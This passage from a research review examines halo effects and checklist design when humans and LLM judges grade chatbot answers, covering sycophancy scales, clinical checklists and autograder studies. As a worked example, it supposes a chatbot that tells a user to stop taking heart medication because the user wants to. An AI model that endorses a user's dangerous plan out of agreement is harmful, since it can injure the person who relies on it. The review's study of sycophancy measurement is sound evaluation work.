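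They explained the result by how people remember behaviour. A student who can't recall how often a lecturer summed up the main points may remember that the lecture was clear, and infer that the lecturer summed up often. The frequency rating then contains the general impression it was meant to exclude. D'Andrade and Shweder had made a more radical argument, that observers see traits as related because the words for them have similar meanings, even when the behaviours don't occur together.

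*Psychometric Characteristics of the Behavioral Observation Scale* tested the method at work with 52 psychiatric aides, using ratings from the aides themselves, their peers and their supervisors. The three sources agreed somewhat, but the ratings were strongly biased by who gave them and didn't separate one kind of performance from another, as one would expect if each rater scored from a general opinion of each aide. The study couldn't measure halo in the usual way because high average scores went with a small spread, as happens when scores bunch near the top of a scale. It found the frequency scale no better than other formats.

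Raters who report behaviour accurately also tend to evaluate it accurately. In *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance*, 44 students watched four graduate student lecturers, then rated how often each had done certain things and how well each had taught. On three of Cronbach's four measures of accuracy, students who were more accurate about frequency were also more accurate about quality. They may have evaluated the lecturers well because they had observed them well, or they may have formed a correct general impression and inferred both sets of ratings from it. In the second case, raters could give accurate ratings on a scale of concrete behaviours without having observed much.

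### Failures of memory and other failures

Much of this evidence comes from people who had to remember what they rated. The aides' supervisors recalled past work, and the graduate students recalled a year of teaching. Even students who rated a lecture immediately afterward relied on memory. People who grade a chatbot's answer can reread it, and an LLM judge has the whole text in its prompt, so neither needs to guess from a general impression whether the answer corrected a date.

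The case against frequency ratings is therefore weaker for AI answers than it looks. In Murphy, Martin and Garcia's experiment, the ratings were less closely tied to general judgements when memory mattered less, which gives some reason for optimism. But no group could check a recording or transcript, so the experiment can't show how much of the connection would remain if raters didn't have to rely on memory.

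Some halo effect would probably remain when graders judge observable items. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study could reread each answer and look up its facts, yet they marked misplaced answers as less factual. A reader with a bad impression of an answer may search harder for errors or resolve doubtful cases against it. Graders also have to rely on memory in long conversations, because someone who has read forty turns is unlikely to reread them all for each item.

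*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that in HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot answers rated by humans, scores for correctness correlated .94 with scores for overall helpfulness. Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, so much of the correlation may reflect a real link between the two qualities. But a correct answer can still be unhelpful, if it is too short, for example, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the correctness labels partly reflect something other than correctness.

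### One item at a time

When studies of LLM judges compare a trait rating with a list of items, they often change several things at once. They ask about each item in a separate call, allow only yes or no answers, and describe the items more concretely. These changes could affect halo differently. Separate calls only stop one verdict from influencing the next, whereas more concrete descriptions leave the judge less to infer and so could reduce the effect of its general impression.

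Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of separate calls by having two judges answer the same yes-or-no items either one at a time or as a single checklist. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on items the graded answer satisfied and on items it didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Separate calls | One checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, verdict only | 69.0% | 61.0% |
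| Qwen2.5 32B, reasons first | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 82.2% | 70.4% |

Separate calls raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points in every case. However, the choice of items may have favoured separate calls. The researchers kept only the items on which four LLM judges disagreed after reading each full checklist, so they may have selected many items that are hard to judge in a checklist and easier to judge alone. The reference labels also came from LLM judges that looked at the disputed items individually. Two people checked 160 of these labels and agreed with 85% of them.

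A judge can become more accurate without showing less halo. Pan and colleagues suggest that judges given a whole checklist may overlook items because they have more to keep track of. Suppose an answer satisfies three of six items and a judge gets two verdicts wrong. If the judge overlooked something, the errors could go in opposite directions and leave the total at three. If a favourable general impression swayed the judge, both errors would probably favour the answer and raise the total to five. Accuracy is four out of six either way, so to detect halo a researcher would need to check whether the errors within an answer tend to go in the same direction.

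Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, but measured agreement with experts who had answered yes-or-no questions about whether AI answers followed their instructions. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put the answers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. GPT-4o's agreement was .464 with separate calls and .167 with one list. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were .445 and .166.

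The advantage of scoring each trait in a separate call was smaller and less consistent when the same judges scored student essays. With separate calls, GPT-4o agreed significantly better with human raters on six of 13 traits but significantly worse on four. Llama did better on 11 traits and worse on none. The essay scores are also a poor test of halo, because removing a judge's halo could lower its agreement with human raters who share it.

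Huynh and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o scored four essay traits in one reply, agreement fell over the first three and rose for the last. On one essay task, agreement was .696 for content, .677 for keeping to the prompt, .595 for language and .652 for narrative. They suggest that the order of the traits may affect LLMs and people differently. But language also had the lowest agreement when GPT-4o scored each trait in a separate call (.627), so at least part of the dip comes from the trait rather than its place in the list.

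The same study gives an indirect sign that a judge's overall opinion still influences its verdicts when each item is judged in a separate call. GPT-4o also gave each AI answer a single score from 1 to 5 for following instructions. The agreement between ranking the answers by this score and ranking them by their share of yes verdicts was .455 when the items were in one list and .640 when they were separate. If most of the agreement came from earlier verdicts influencing later ones, separate calls should have weakened it. More accurate verdicts could also explain the increase, since a good answer deserves both a high score and many yeses. The result is compatible with little halo, but gives no evidence that separate calls removed it.

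In the essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters*, rating each trait in a separate call roughly halved the residual correlation between traits, but the audit did not test observable items.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges assessed 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion from seven public datasets, seeing the same criteria either one at a time or as a whole rubric. The researchers mainly wanted to see whether a cheaper "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, could replace these judges. Most comparisons used a decision model called Jev.

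Having the LLM judges score each criterion in a separate call, instead of the whole rubric at once, didn't change the main conclusions or remove severity and the errors that judges share. The LLM judges' accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in eight of 27 comparisons with single criteria and in seven with whole rubrics. On six of the seven sets of texts with graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges scored lower than people on average, whichever method the LLM judges used. The LLM judges repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors with both methods (96.0% and 96.8%).

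These results don't contradict the gains that Pan and colleagues found. Accuracy on individual items could change without altering how the LLM judges compare with Jev, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't select items on which judges disagree. They made single-criterion judging their main method partly because of research on halo, but the comparisons in their main results concern accuracy and agreement. For Luna and Gemini, judging one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric.

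### Yes-or-no answers

A general impression can change a grader's answer from no to yes, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the yes-or-no format on halo. Huynh and colleagues found better agreement with people for a single score from 1 to 5 (.536 for GPT-4o) than for separate yes-or-no items (.464). But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the items were also more specific than the overall question and a two-answer scale produces many ties.

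Comparing results across datasets is even less useful. Rao and Callison-Burch's three LLM judges were right on 76% to 79% of yes-or-no items for chemistry answers, but matched the human score on only 14% to 30% of trait ratings for learners' essays. A judge that guesses is right more often when there are only two possible answers, and the texts and criteria also differed.

The yes-or-no format also leaves room for leniency. Huynh and colleagues noticed that judges given a whole list of questions leaned heavily toward yes, while answers from separate calls looked more like people's. In Pan and colleagues' study, three judges scored the same set of answers from one model. With a checklist and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met, and GPT-4o marked 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which is still a 12-point difference in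 severity. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much each one narrowed the range.

To distinguish a judge that tends to say yes from one influenced by a favourable impression of the answer, researchers can include items for which yes is bad, such as "repeats the false date". *GIM* includes items for both good features and faults. Suppose a form has six of each, and a judge that tends to say yes does so wrongly for two good features and two faults. The answer gains two points and loses two, so the total is unchanged. A judge with a favourable impression would instead wrongly credit the answer with two good features and overlook two faults, which raises the total by four.

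Contreras reversed the wording of statements at random to offset any tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If half the graders rate "the answer is cautious" and half rate its opposite, that tendency cancels out on average. A favourable impression of the answer doesn't cancel out, because it can make a grader agree with the desirable statement and reject the undesirable one.

### More concrete wording

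Making the wording of items more concrete most directly tests whether raters show less halo when they have to infer less, but researchers have rarely studied that change alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) comes closest, because it varied the detail of the instructions and the rating scale separately. More detailed criteria for rating chatbot dialogue made a judge's scores more consistent across versions of the prompt, which isn't by itself evidence of less halo. The added detail hardly improved how reliably the scores distinguished good answers from bad ones, which depended more on the scale.

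Huynh and colleagues gave judges each criterion in a separate call, then added scored examples and more context to the criteria. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose for all 13 essay traits, including from .452 to .554 for word choice, but Llama's agreement on word choice fell from .547 to .507. On the yes-or-no items about instructions, GPT-4o's agreement barely changed (.464 before, .471 after). Huynh and colleagues note that the example essays responded to the same task as the essay being scored, while the examples for instructions came with different questions. A relevant example may clarify a standard for a judge, but the study didn't test whether it makes scores for different traits more independent.

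Rao and Callison-Burch propose a more direct test of wording, which they haven't run. Their judges seldom gave learners' essays either of the top two levels, which made up 36% of the human labels. The proposed grammar scale would name observable features and omit "native-like" from the description of the top level. The test would show whether concrete descriptions reduce severity, and comparing grammar scores with scores for other traits could also show whether they reduce halo.

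### Agreement about guardedness and deference

Graders should agree more about a trait if it has visible signs in the text. Contreras's study of 25 models allows a comparison, because people and three LLM judges rated the same five traits. Guardedness meant caution and refusal, and responsiveness meant adapting to the user. Boldness was originality and confidence, while deference meant staying within the user's framing and withholding judgement. The table gives intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

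| Trait | Among LLM judges | Among people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .82 | .43 | .51 |
| Verbosity | .61 | .42 | .45 |
| Responsiveness | .49 | .18 | .42 |
| Boldness | .43 | .25 | .16 |
| Deference | .31 | .20 | .12 |

The human figures are for averages over several raters and the LLM figures are for single judges, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Guardedness ranks highest in all three columns. Deference ranks at or near the bottom of each, which is a concern for ratings of sycophancy, a closely related trait. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms, which may differ between judges.

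A reader can often see whether a chatbot refused a request, so the pattern fits the idea that visible traits are easier to rate. But the pattern could also arise because the answers varied more in guardedness than in deference. Suppose two judges make independent errors with a variance of 1 on both traits. If the answers' true scores have a variance of 4 for guardedness and 0.5 for deference, the judges' scores will correlate .80 for guardedness and .33 for deference, even though the judges are equally accurate on both.

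Guardedness was also harder to observe than the graders' agreement suggests, since they agreed without relying on one obvious sign of it, phrases typical of refusals. Contreras counted these phrases in each model's answers. The counts correlated −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness and only .05 with LLM judges' ratings, probably because the phrases captured polite deflections instead of caution.

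High agreement doesn't rule out halo either, because graders may share the same impression. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts with graded scales, so the judges have something in common that people don't share.

### A direct test of halo in observable items

The studies of LLM judges differ in what they changed and what they measured:

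| Comparison | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Separate calls | Halo in trait ratings of essays |
| Pan and colleagues | Separate calls | Accuracy on yes-or-no items |
| Huynh and colleagues, separate calls or one list | Separate calls | Agreement with people |
| Huynh and colleagues, added examples | Examples and context | Agreement with people |
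| Rao and Callison-Burch | Separate calls | Accuracy and agreement |
| *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* | Wording and scale, separately | Consistency and reliability |

Only the essay audit measured halo, and it used trait ratings. There is fairly good evidence that judging items separately improves accuracy, but these studies don't establish that judges of AI answers show less halo on observable items than on traits.

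Researchers could test whether a grader's general impression affects its judgment of observable items by using pairs of answers that state the same facts in a friendly and a blunt style. An LLM judge would answer one question about each version, either "Does the answer correct the user's false date?" or "How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 7?" If the friendly style raised the accuracy rating but didn't change the verdict on the date, the general impression would have affected the trait rating but not the observable item.

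The two questions differ in format as well as wording, so the test would also need a yes-or-no version of "Is this answer accurate?" If friendliness changed that verdict as often as it changed the verdict on the date, the format would explain the improvement. Some answers should correct the date only in passing, because friendliness might sway a judge only when the text leaves room for doubt.

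## Whether the items add up to the trait

A grader can judge every observable item correctly and still produce a total that misrepresents the trait. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel fine and plan to stop taking their heart medication. The chatbot answers, "That makes sense. You can stop today." A sycophancy form has five items: praising the question, complimenting the user, calling the plan excellent, thanking the user for sharing, and apologising needlessly. The correct score is 0 out of 5, although the chatbot has endorsed a plan that could kill the user.

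The fault here is in the list, which leaves out part of the trait, and not in a halo effect. A list can also count the same thing more than once, or give credit for an item even when the other items it depends on don't hold.

### Items that leave out part of the trait

Adding the item "endorses a harmful plan" would fix the medication form, but someone has to foresee the need for it, which is hard because people don't state everything they expect. In one benchmark for AI-written research reports, described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, 39.4% of the criteria were expectations that users have but never mention.

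Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, some standard of quality is completely uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof rules out a list that works for every purpose, but it leaves open whether a particular list of sycophancy items captures what people mean by sycophancy.

A list may even make a judge less likely to notice what the list omits. According to Chen and colleagues, lists of criteria made LLM judges more accurate on ordinary answers but less accurate on answers designed to mislead them. Language models tend to write lists that focus on format and length. In one study in the survey, replacing such lists with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a list to 42.9% with a carelessly generated one.

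Test developers often check a list by asking a panel of experts whether each item is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the item's content validity ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6. This check can find items that don't belong, but not items that are missing. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted half the items from each of 60 expert-written lists for grading AI agents. The average ratio stayed about the same because the panel judged only the remaining items. To find gaps, test developers would have to ask the panel what a good list should contain before showing them the existing one.

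### Items that count the same thing twice

Suppose a sycophancy form has three items about flattery and one about endorsing a harmful plan, each worth one point. A user tells two chatbots that they plan to stop taking their medication. The first calls the plan brilliant and the user clever, but firmly warns them not to stop, and scores 3. The second tells the user to stop, without flattery, and scores 1. Adding up the items gives flattery three times the weight of dangerous agreement, although nobody chose that weighting.

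Items that often occur together aren't necessarily duplicates. Flattery and uncritical agreement may appear in the same answers and still be separate faults, in which case dropping one would leave part of the trait unmeasured. One way to check for duplicates is to try writing an answer that has one feature and not the other. This is easy for flattery and uncritical agreement, but hard for "compliments the user" and "says something flattering about the user".

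A common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, Cronbach's alpha, makes repetition look like an improvement. For n items with an average correlation of r:

alpha = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three items that correlate .30 with each other have an alpha of .56. If the developer adds a reworded copy of each, and each copy correlates .90 with its original, the average correlation among the six items rises to .42 and alpha to .81. The form seems much more reliable, although the reworded items cover nothing new.

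### Items that matter only if others hold

A plain sum counts each item regardless of how the answer did on the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where this goes wrong. An answer shouldn't get full credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical caveat if it gives no medical advice.

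They propose reducing an item's score when the item it depends on probably fails. With one such dependency, the rule is:

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's probability that the item holds, q is the probability that the other item holds, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if the other item doesn't hold. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the other item decides whether this one applies. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 10% sure that its facts are right. The plain sum is 1.0. With λ = 0.2, the score for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, and the total falls to about 0.35.

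Giving no credit when a prerequisite fails is simpler, but a single wrong verdict can then cancel several correct ones. When Lv and colleagues used the scores to train two small language models, the models' benchmark averages were 64.0 and 64.1 with this strict rule, 66.4 and 66.6 with the plain sum, and 72.6 and 73.9 with the gradual rule. These figures measure the trained models' performance, not how closely the totals matched expert grades, so they are only indirect evidence that the gradual rule measures quality better.

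Even independent items may differ in importance. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written lists with a panel's judgments of which items were essential. In 10 of the 48 lists where they could make the comparison, the less essential items tended to have greater weights. On average, an answer could fail one essential item, satisfy all the others and still keep up to 95% of the score. But the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles, so the human experts who wrote the lists may have been right about some of the weights.

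If "endorses a harmful plan" is one of ten equally weighted items, the answer about the medication gets only 1 out of 10 for sycophancy. A developer could instead fail any answer with this fault, but then a judge who wrongly marked that one item as present would fail a good answer.

### Old errors in the new total

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Now suppose a list has ten desirable behaviours, such as "says which claims are uncertain", and an answer shows k of them. The grader notices 90% of the behaviours that are present and wrongly reports 20% of those that are absent. The expected count is:

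0.9k + 0.2(10 − k) = 2 + 0.7k

An answer with one of the behaviours scores 2.7 on average, and an answer with nine scores 8.3. The true difference of 8 shrinks to 5.6, as it would with central tendency, even though the grader only answered yes or no. The low score is off by 1.7 points and the high score by 0.7, because an answer with few of the behaviours gives the grader more chances to report one that isn't there.

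If researchers knew the two error rates, they could subtract 2 from each count and divide by 0.7. The corrected counts would be right on average but noisier. If errors are independent, the count for an answer with four behaviours has a standard deviation of about 1.15, which the correction raises to 1.64.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all answers. Suppose the grader still notices 90% of the behaviours that are present, but wrongly reports 30% of the absent ones when an answer is polite and 10% when it is curt. For two answers with four behaviours each, the expected counts are:

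- Polite: 3.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.4
- Curt: 3.6 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2

The polite answer gains 1.2 items from its tone, which is halo. A longer list doesn't reduce this bias. With 20 items, eight of them present, the gap is 2.4 items, still 12% of the list. Random errors become smaller relative to the length of the list, so the false difference would look more certain. If politeness affects a list for another trait in the same way, the two totals will correlate just as two trait ratings would.

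### The Social Sycophancy Scale

The Social Sycophancy Scale is an example of how researchers choose items, although many of its statements require more inference than items about observable behaviour do. Rehani and colleagues derived nine aspects of sycophancy and 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier research. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation with a chatbot and rated it on the statements.

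The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together. After the first study they kept eight statements that each belonged clearly to one group, and brought back eight others that seemed important in theory. The second study reduced these 16 to the final eight, and the third tested the result on new readers and conversations. The eight statements form three groups:

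- Uncritical Agreement: supported A's viewpoint, disagreed with A's points (reversed), questioned A's assumptions (reversed)
- Obsequiousness: showed excessive flattery, appeared eager to please A, prioritised getting in A's good graces
- Excitement: was enthusiastic about the conversation, appeared excited to engage with A

The correlations between the three factors ranged from .27 to .62 in the second study and from .44 to .58 in the third. A single-factor model fitted the third study's data significantly worse, so readers didn't treat sycophancy as a single quality.

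The scale may leave out part of the trait. Several dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise, but Rehani and colleagues dropped the statements about sincerity because of statistical problems. A statement can describe something essential to the trait even if it doesn't fit with the others. The researchers also suggest that Excitement is, at least in theory, the part least necessary for sycophancy.

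The overall score also involves some double counting, because the statements about disagreeing and questioning assumptions correlated more than their shared factor could explain, probably because they mean nearly the same thing. Uncritical Agreement has three of the eight statements and Excitement only two, so they count for 37.5% and 25% of the overall score. This unequal weighting matters little in the second study, where the chatbot instructed to flatter scored 1.39 points higher overall than the one instructed to challenge the user. Weighting the three parts equally would have made the gap 1.28.

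The more serious problem is that supporting someone's viewpoint is sycophantic only if the support is unwarranted. A chatbot that agrees with a correct statement gets the same points for Uncritical Agreement as one that agrees with a false one. Rehani and colleagues designed the scale for conversations without right answers, so they couldn't make this item depend on whether the user was right.

The overall average can also hide a serious fault in one part. If readers gave the chatbot in the medication example a 5 on all three statements about agreement, after reversal, and a 1 on everything else, its average would be (15 + 3 + 2) / 8 = 2.5. Its dangerous answer would therefore seem less sycophantic than the chatbot instructed to challenge users in the second study, which averaged 2.70, even though the answer would have the highest possible score for Uncritical Agreement.

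### Sycophancy and perceived empathy

Readers who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic, with correlations of .32 in the second study and .24 in the third. Since the same person gave both ratings after reading one conversation, this could be halo. The separate parts of the scale help to narrow down the explanation. Each cell gives the correlations for the second and third studies:

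| Part of the scale | Empathy | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | .34 and .34 | −.01 and .02 | −.08 and .00 |
| Obsequiousness | .09 and −.06 | −.26 and −.34 | −.27 and −.33 |
| Excitement | .45 and .45 | .24 and .25 | .26 and .26 |

A good general impression of a chatbot should raise its ratings for trust and information along with empathy. Uncritical Agreement correlated only with empathy, so a general impression probably doesn't explain that link. The chatbots that agreed more may really have shown more concern, or readers may see taking someone's side as part of empathy.

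Halo is more plausible for Excitement. Readers who saw more of it gave better ratings on nearly everything, including how useful the chatbot would be for getting a job done. Enthusiasm is little evidence of that kind of usefulness, but the more enthusiastic chatbots may also have given fuller and better answers.

Rehani and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic. This suggests that the two qualities can occur together in chatbots' writing, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation in readers' ratings is real. Researchers could test this by having different people rate the empathy and the sycophancy of the same conversations, which would remove halo caused by a rater's private impressions but not by impressions that raters share. They could also write answers that show concern while disagreeing with the user.

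Adding the parts together can also conceal how each one relates to trust. In the table, the overall sycophancy score had almost no correlation with trust (−.08 and −.11), because the negative correlation for Obsequiousness and the positive one for Excitement largely cancelled out.

### LLM judges on the same scale

Three LLM judges rated 838 conversations on the eight statements, and all three clearly separated the two versions of the chatbot. They separated them by a similar amount on every part of the scale, however, while people did not:

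| Graders | Gap in Uncritical Agreement | Gap in Obsequiousness | Gap in Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, second study | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0.42 |
| People, third study | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 2.55 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

The gap in Excitement was between a quarter and a third of the gap in Uncritical Agreement for people, but over 80% for the LLM judges. Without reference scores for excitement, we can't tell whether this is halo. Either way, Rehani and colleagues go too far in concluding that LLM judges can do what human raters do. The judges could tell the two versions apart, but an answer's pattern of scores across the three parts would depend on who graded it. At one point, the paper's discussion also names different models as judges from those in its methods.

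### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared item lists with overall judgments for decades. In a clinical skills examination, candidates perform a task at each of several stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or rates qualities such as organisation and technique on a general scale.

Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, found that experts' overall ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and had better evidence of validity. The overall ratings did not improve when examiners also filled in a checklist.

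In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges and colleagues (1999) found that experienced doctors received higher overall ratings than trainees but lower checklist scores. The checklist gave points for thoroughness, which is only part of competence, so an experienced doctor who reached the right diagnosis with fewer questions may have lost a point for each question left out.

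A later systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) was more favourable to checklists, finding that examiners agreed with one another about as well on them as on overall ratings. Overall ratings were still more consistent across stations, and one scale could be used for many tasks, whereas each task needed its own checklist. All of this evidence comes from trained examiners who watched people perform, so it gives little reason to trust an overall rating from a crowdworker or LLM without knowledge of the subject.

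### RAND's "single rubric"

Recent tests on AI answers seem at first to support the same conclusion. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend a "single rubric" over more elaborate methods and report that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points.

Those figures compare better judge models with weaker ones that used the same kind of prompt, a single rubric that contains the full scoring instructions and asks for one score. The reduction therefore comes from using better models, not from using an overall judgment instead of a list of items. The single score may also reflect specific items rather than a general impression. For one set of biology questions, the instructions listed between 1 and 22 things to look for in each answer, and the judge had to consider them all at once.

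The more relevant comparison is in the report's appendix. Judges either gave one score or checked each item in a separate call. The table shows how far their scores were from the expert score on average, as a percentage of the scale. In the first task, the judges graded an AI model's answers to the biology questions. In the second, they graded AI agents that tried to order DNA online.

| Judge | Biology, one score | Biology, item list | Ordering, one score | Ordering, item list |
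|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On the biology answers, the list helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble tracking many criteria at once. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Current judges are also more capable than any of the five. On the ordering task, a single score worked better than the list for every judge.

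Dev and colleagues also had a language model break the scoring instructions for student essays and for harmful chatbot answers into smaller criteria. Scoring by these criteria was less accurate than giving one overall score in all ten comparisons. For GPT-4.1, the error rose only from 13.4% to 13.6% on essays, but from 9.8% to 23.5% on harmful answers. The criteria may have been poor, since a model wrote them and the researchers set their weights using artificial answers. The essay comparison also favoured a judge that gives one overall score, because the experts had scored the essays that way.

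### When there is an official answer

Detailed criteria may add little if the judge already knows the correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six language model configurations graded AI answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. For 12 of the questions, the judges graded the same answers again with less guidance.

The judges' agreement (an intraclass correlation) was .880 when they had the official answer and detailed criteria, and .888 when they had the official answer alone. With neither, agreement fell to .628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The scores of different answers stayed as far apart as before on two questions that a judge could solve for itself, one of them in mathematics, but the spread shrank to about a third of its earlier size on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer.

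The experiment was small and had no human markers, so it shows that judges agreed without the criteria but doesn't establish that their scores were right. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer. The finding is most relevant to items such as "corrects the user's false date", where giving the judge the correct date may help more than describing a good correction. Items about warmth or sycophancy usually have no official answer to give the judge.

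### Lawyers' checklists and comparisons

The strongest evidence against item lists comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers graded AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been prompted to write work at three levels of quality for each task. The lawyers either scored the work against a list of criteria written by legal experts or chose the better of two pieces. The choices had an average rank correlation of .908 with the intended order of quality, compared with .150 for the list scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

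This doesn't show that an overall rating would work better than a list, because nobody gave overall ratings. People may find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to score one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the prompts raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, and that nobody had checked the lists against graded answers. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a list is designed to record those differences.

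The first of these objections matters especially for halo. If every aspect of quality rises and falls together, a grader who relies entirely on a general impression will still put the answers in the right order, so the test couldn't penalise halo. The test would be harder for such a grader if some answers were well written but legally wrong, and others clumsy but correct. According to *SoK*, an LLM judge that compared answers with each other while seeing the list did as well on American law exams as one that scored them against the list, so comparison can also be combined with a list.

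### Using both

Item lists are most likely to work when the requirements are known in advance, a grader can tell from the text whether an answer meets them, and each requirement counts more or less separately. They also suit developers who need to know what went wrong, since a score of 6 out of 10 comes with four specific failures. Overall judgments work better when good answers can take many forms or when quality depends on how the parts fit together, provided that the grader is competent to judge. They can also distinguish an excellent answer from an adequate one when both satisfy all ten items and so tie on the list. Chen and colleagues describe this loss of resolution among the best answers as a general weakness of such lists.

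An overall rating and a list of items can be checked against each other. A grader who rates the medication answer 7 out of 7 for sycophancy, when it scores 0 out of 5 on the list, has probably noticed something that the list omits. If three kinds of flattery are marked on the list but the overall rating is low, the items may all describe the same sentence, or the praise may have been deserved. The grader could also be wrong, so someone has to read the answer to find out why the two scores differ.

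For the check to work, the overall rating and the item scores should come from different graders or separate calls, so that neither influences the other. The two results should stay separate until someone has explained why they disagree. Averaging them would give the medication answer a middling score and hide both the danger of the answer and the gap in the list.
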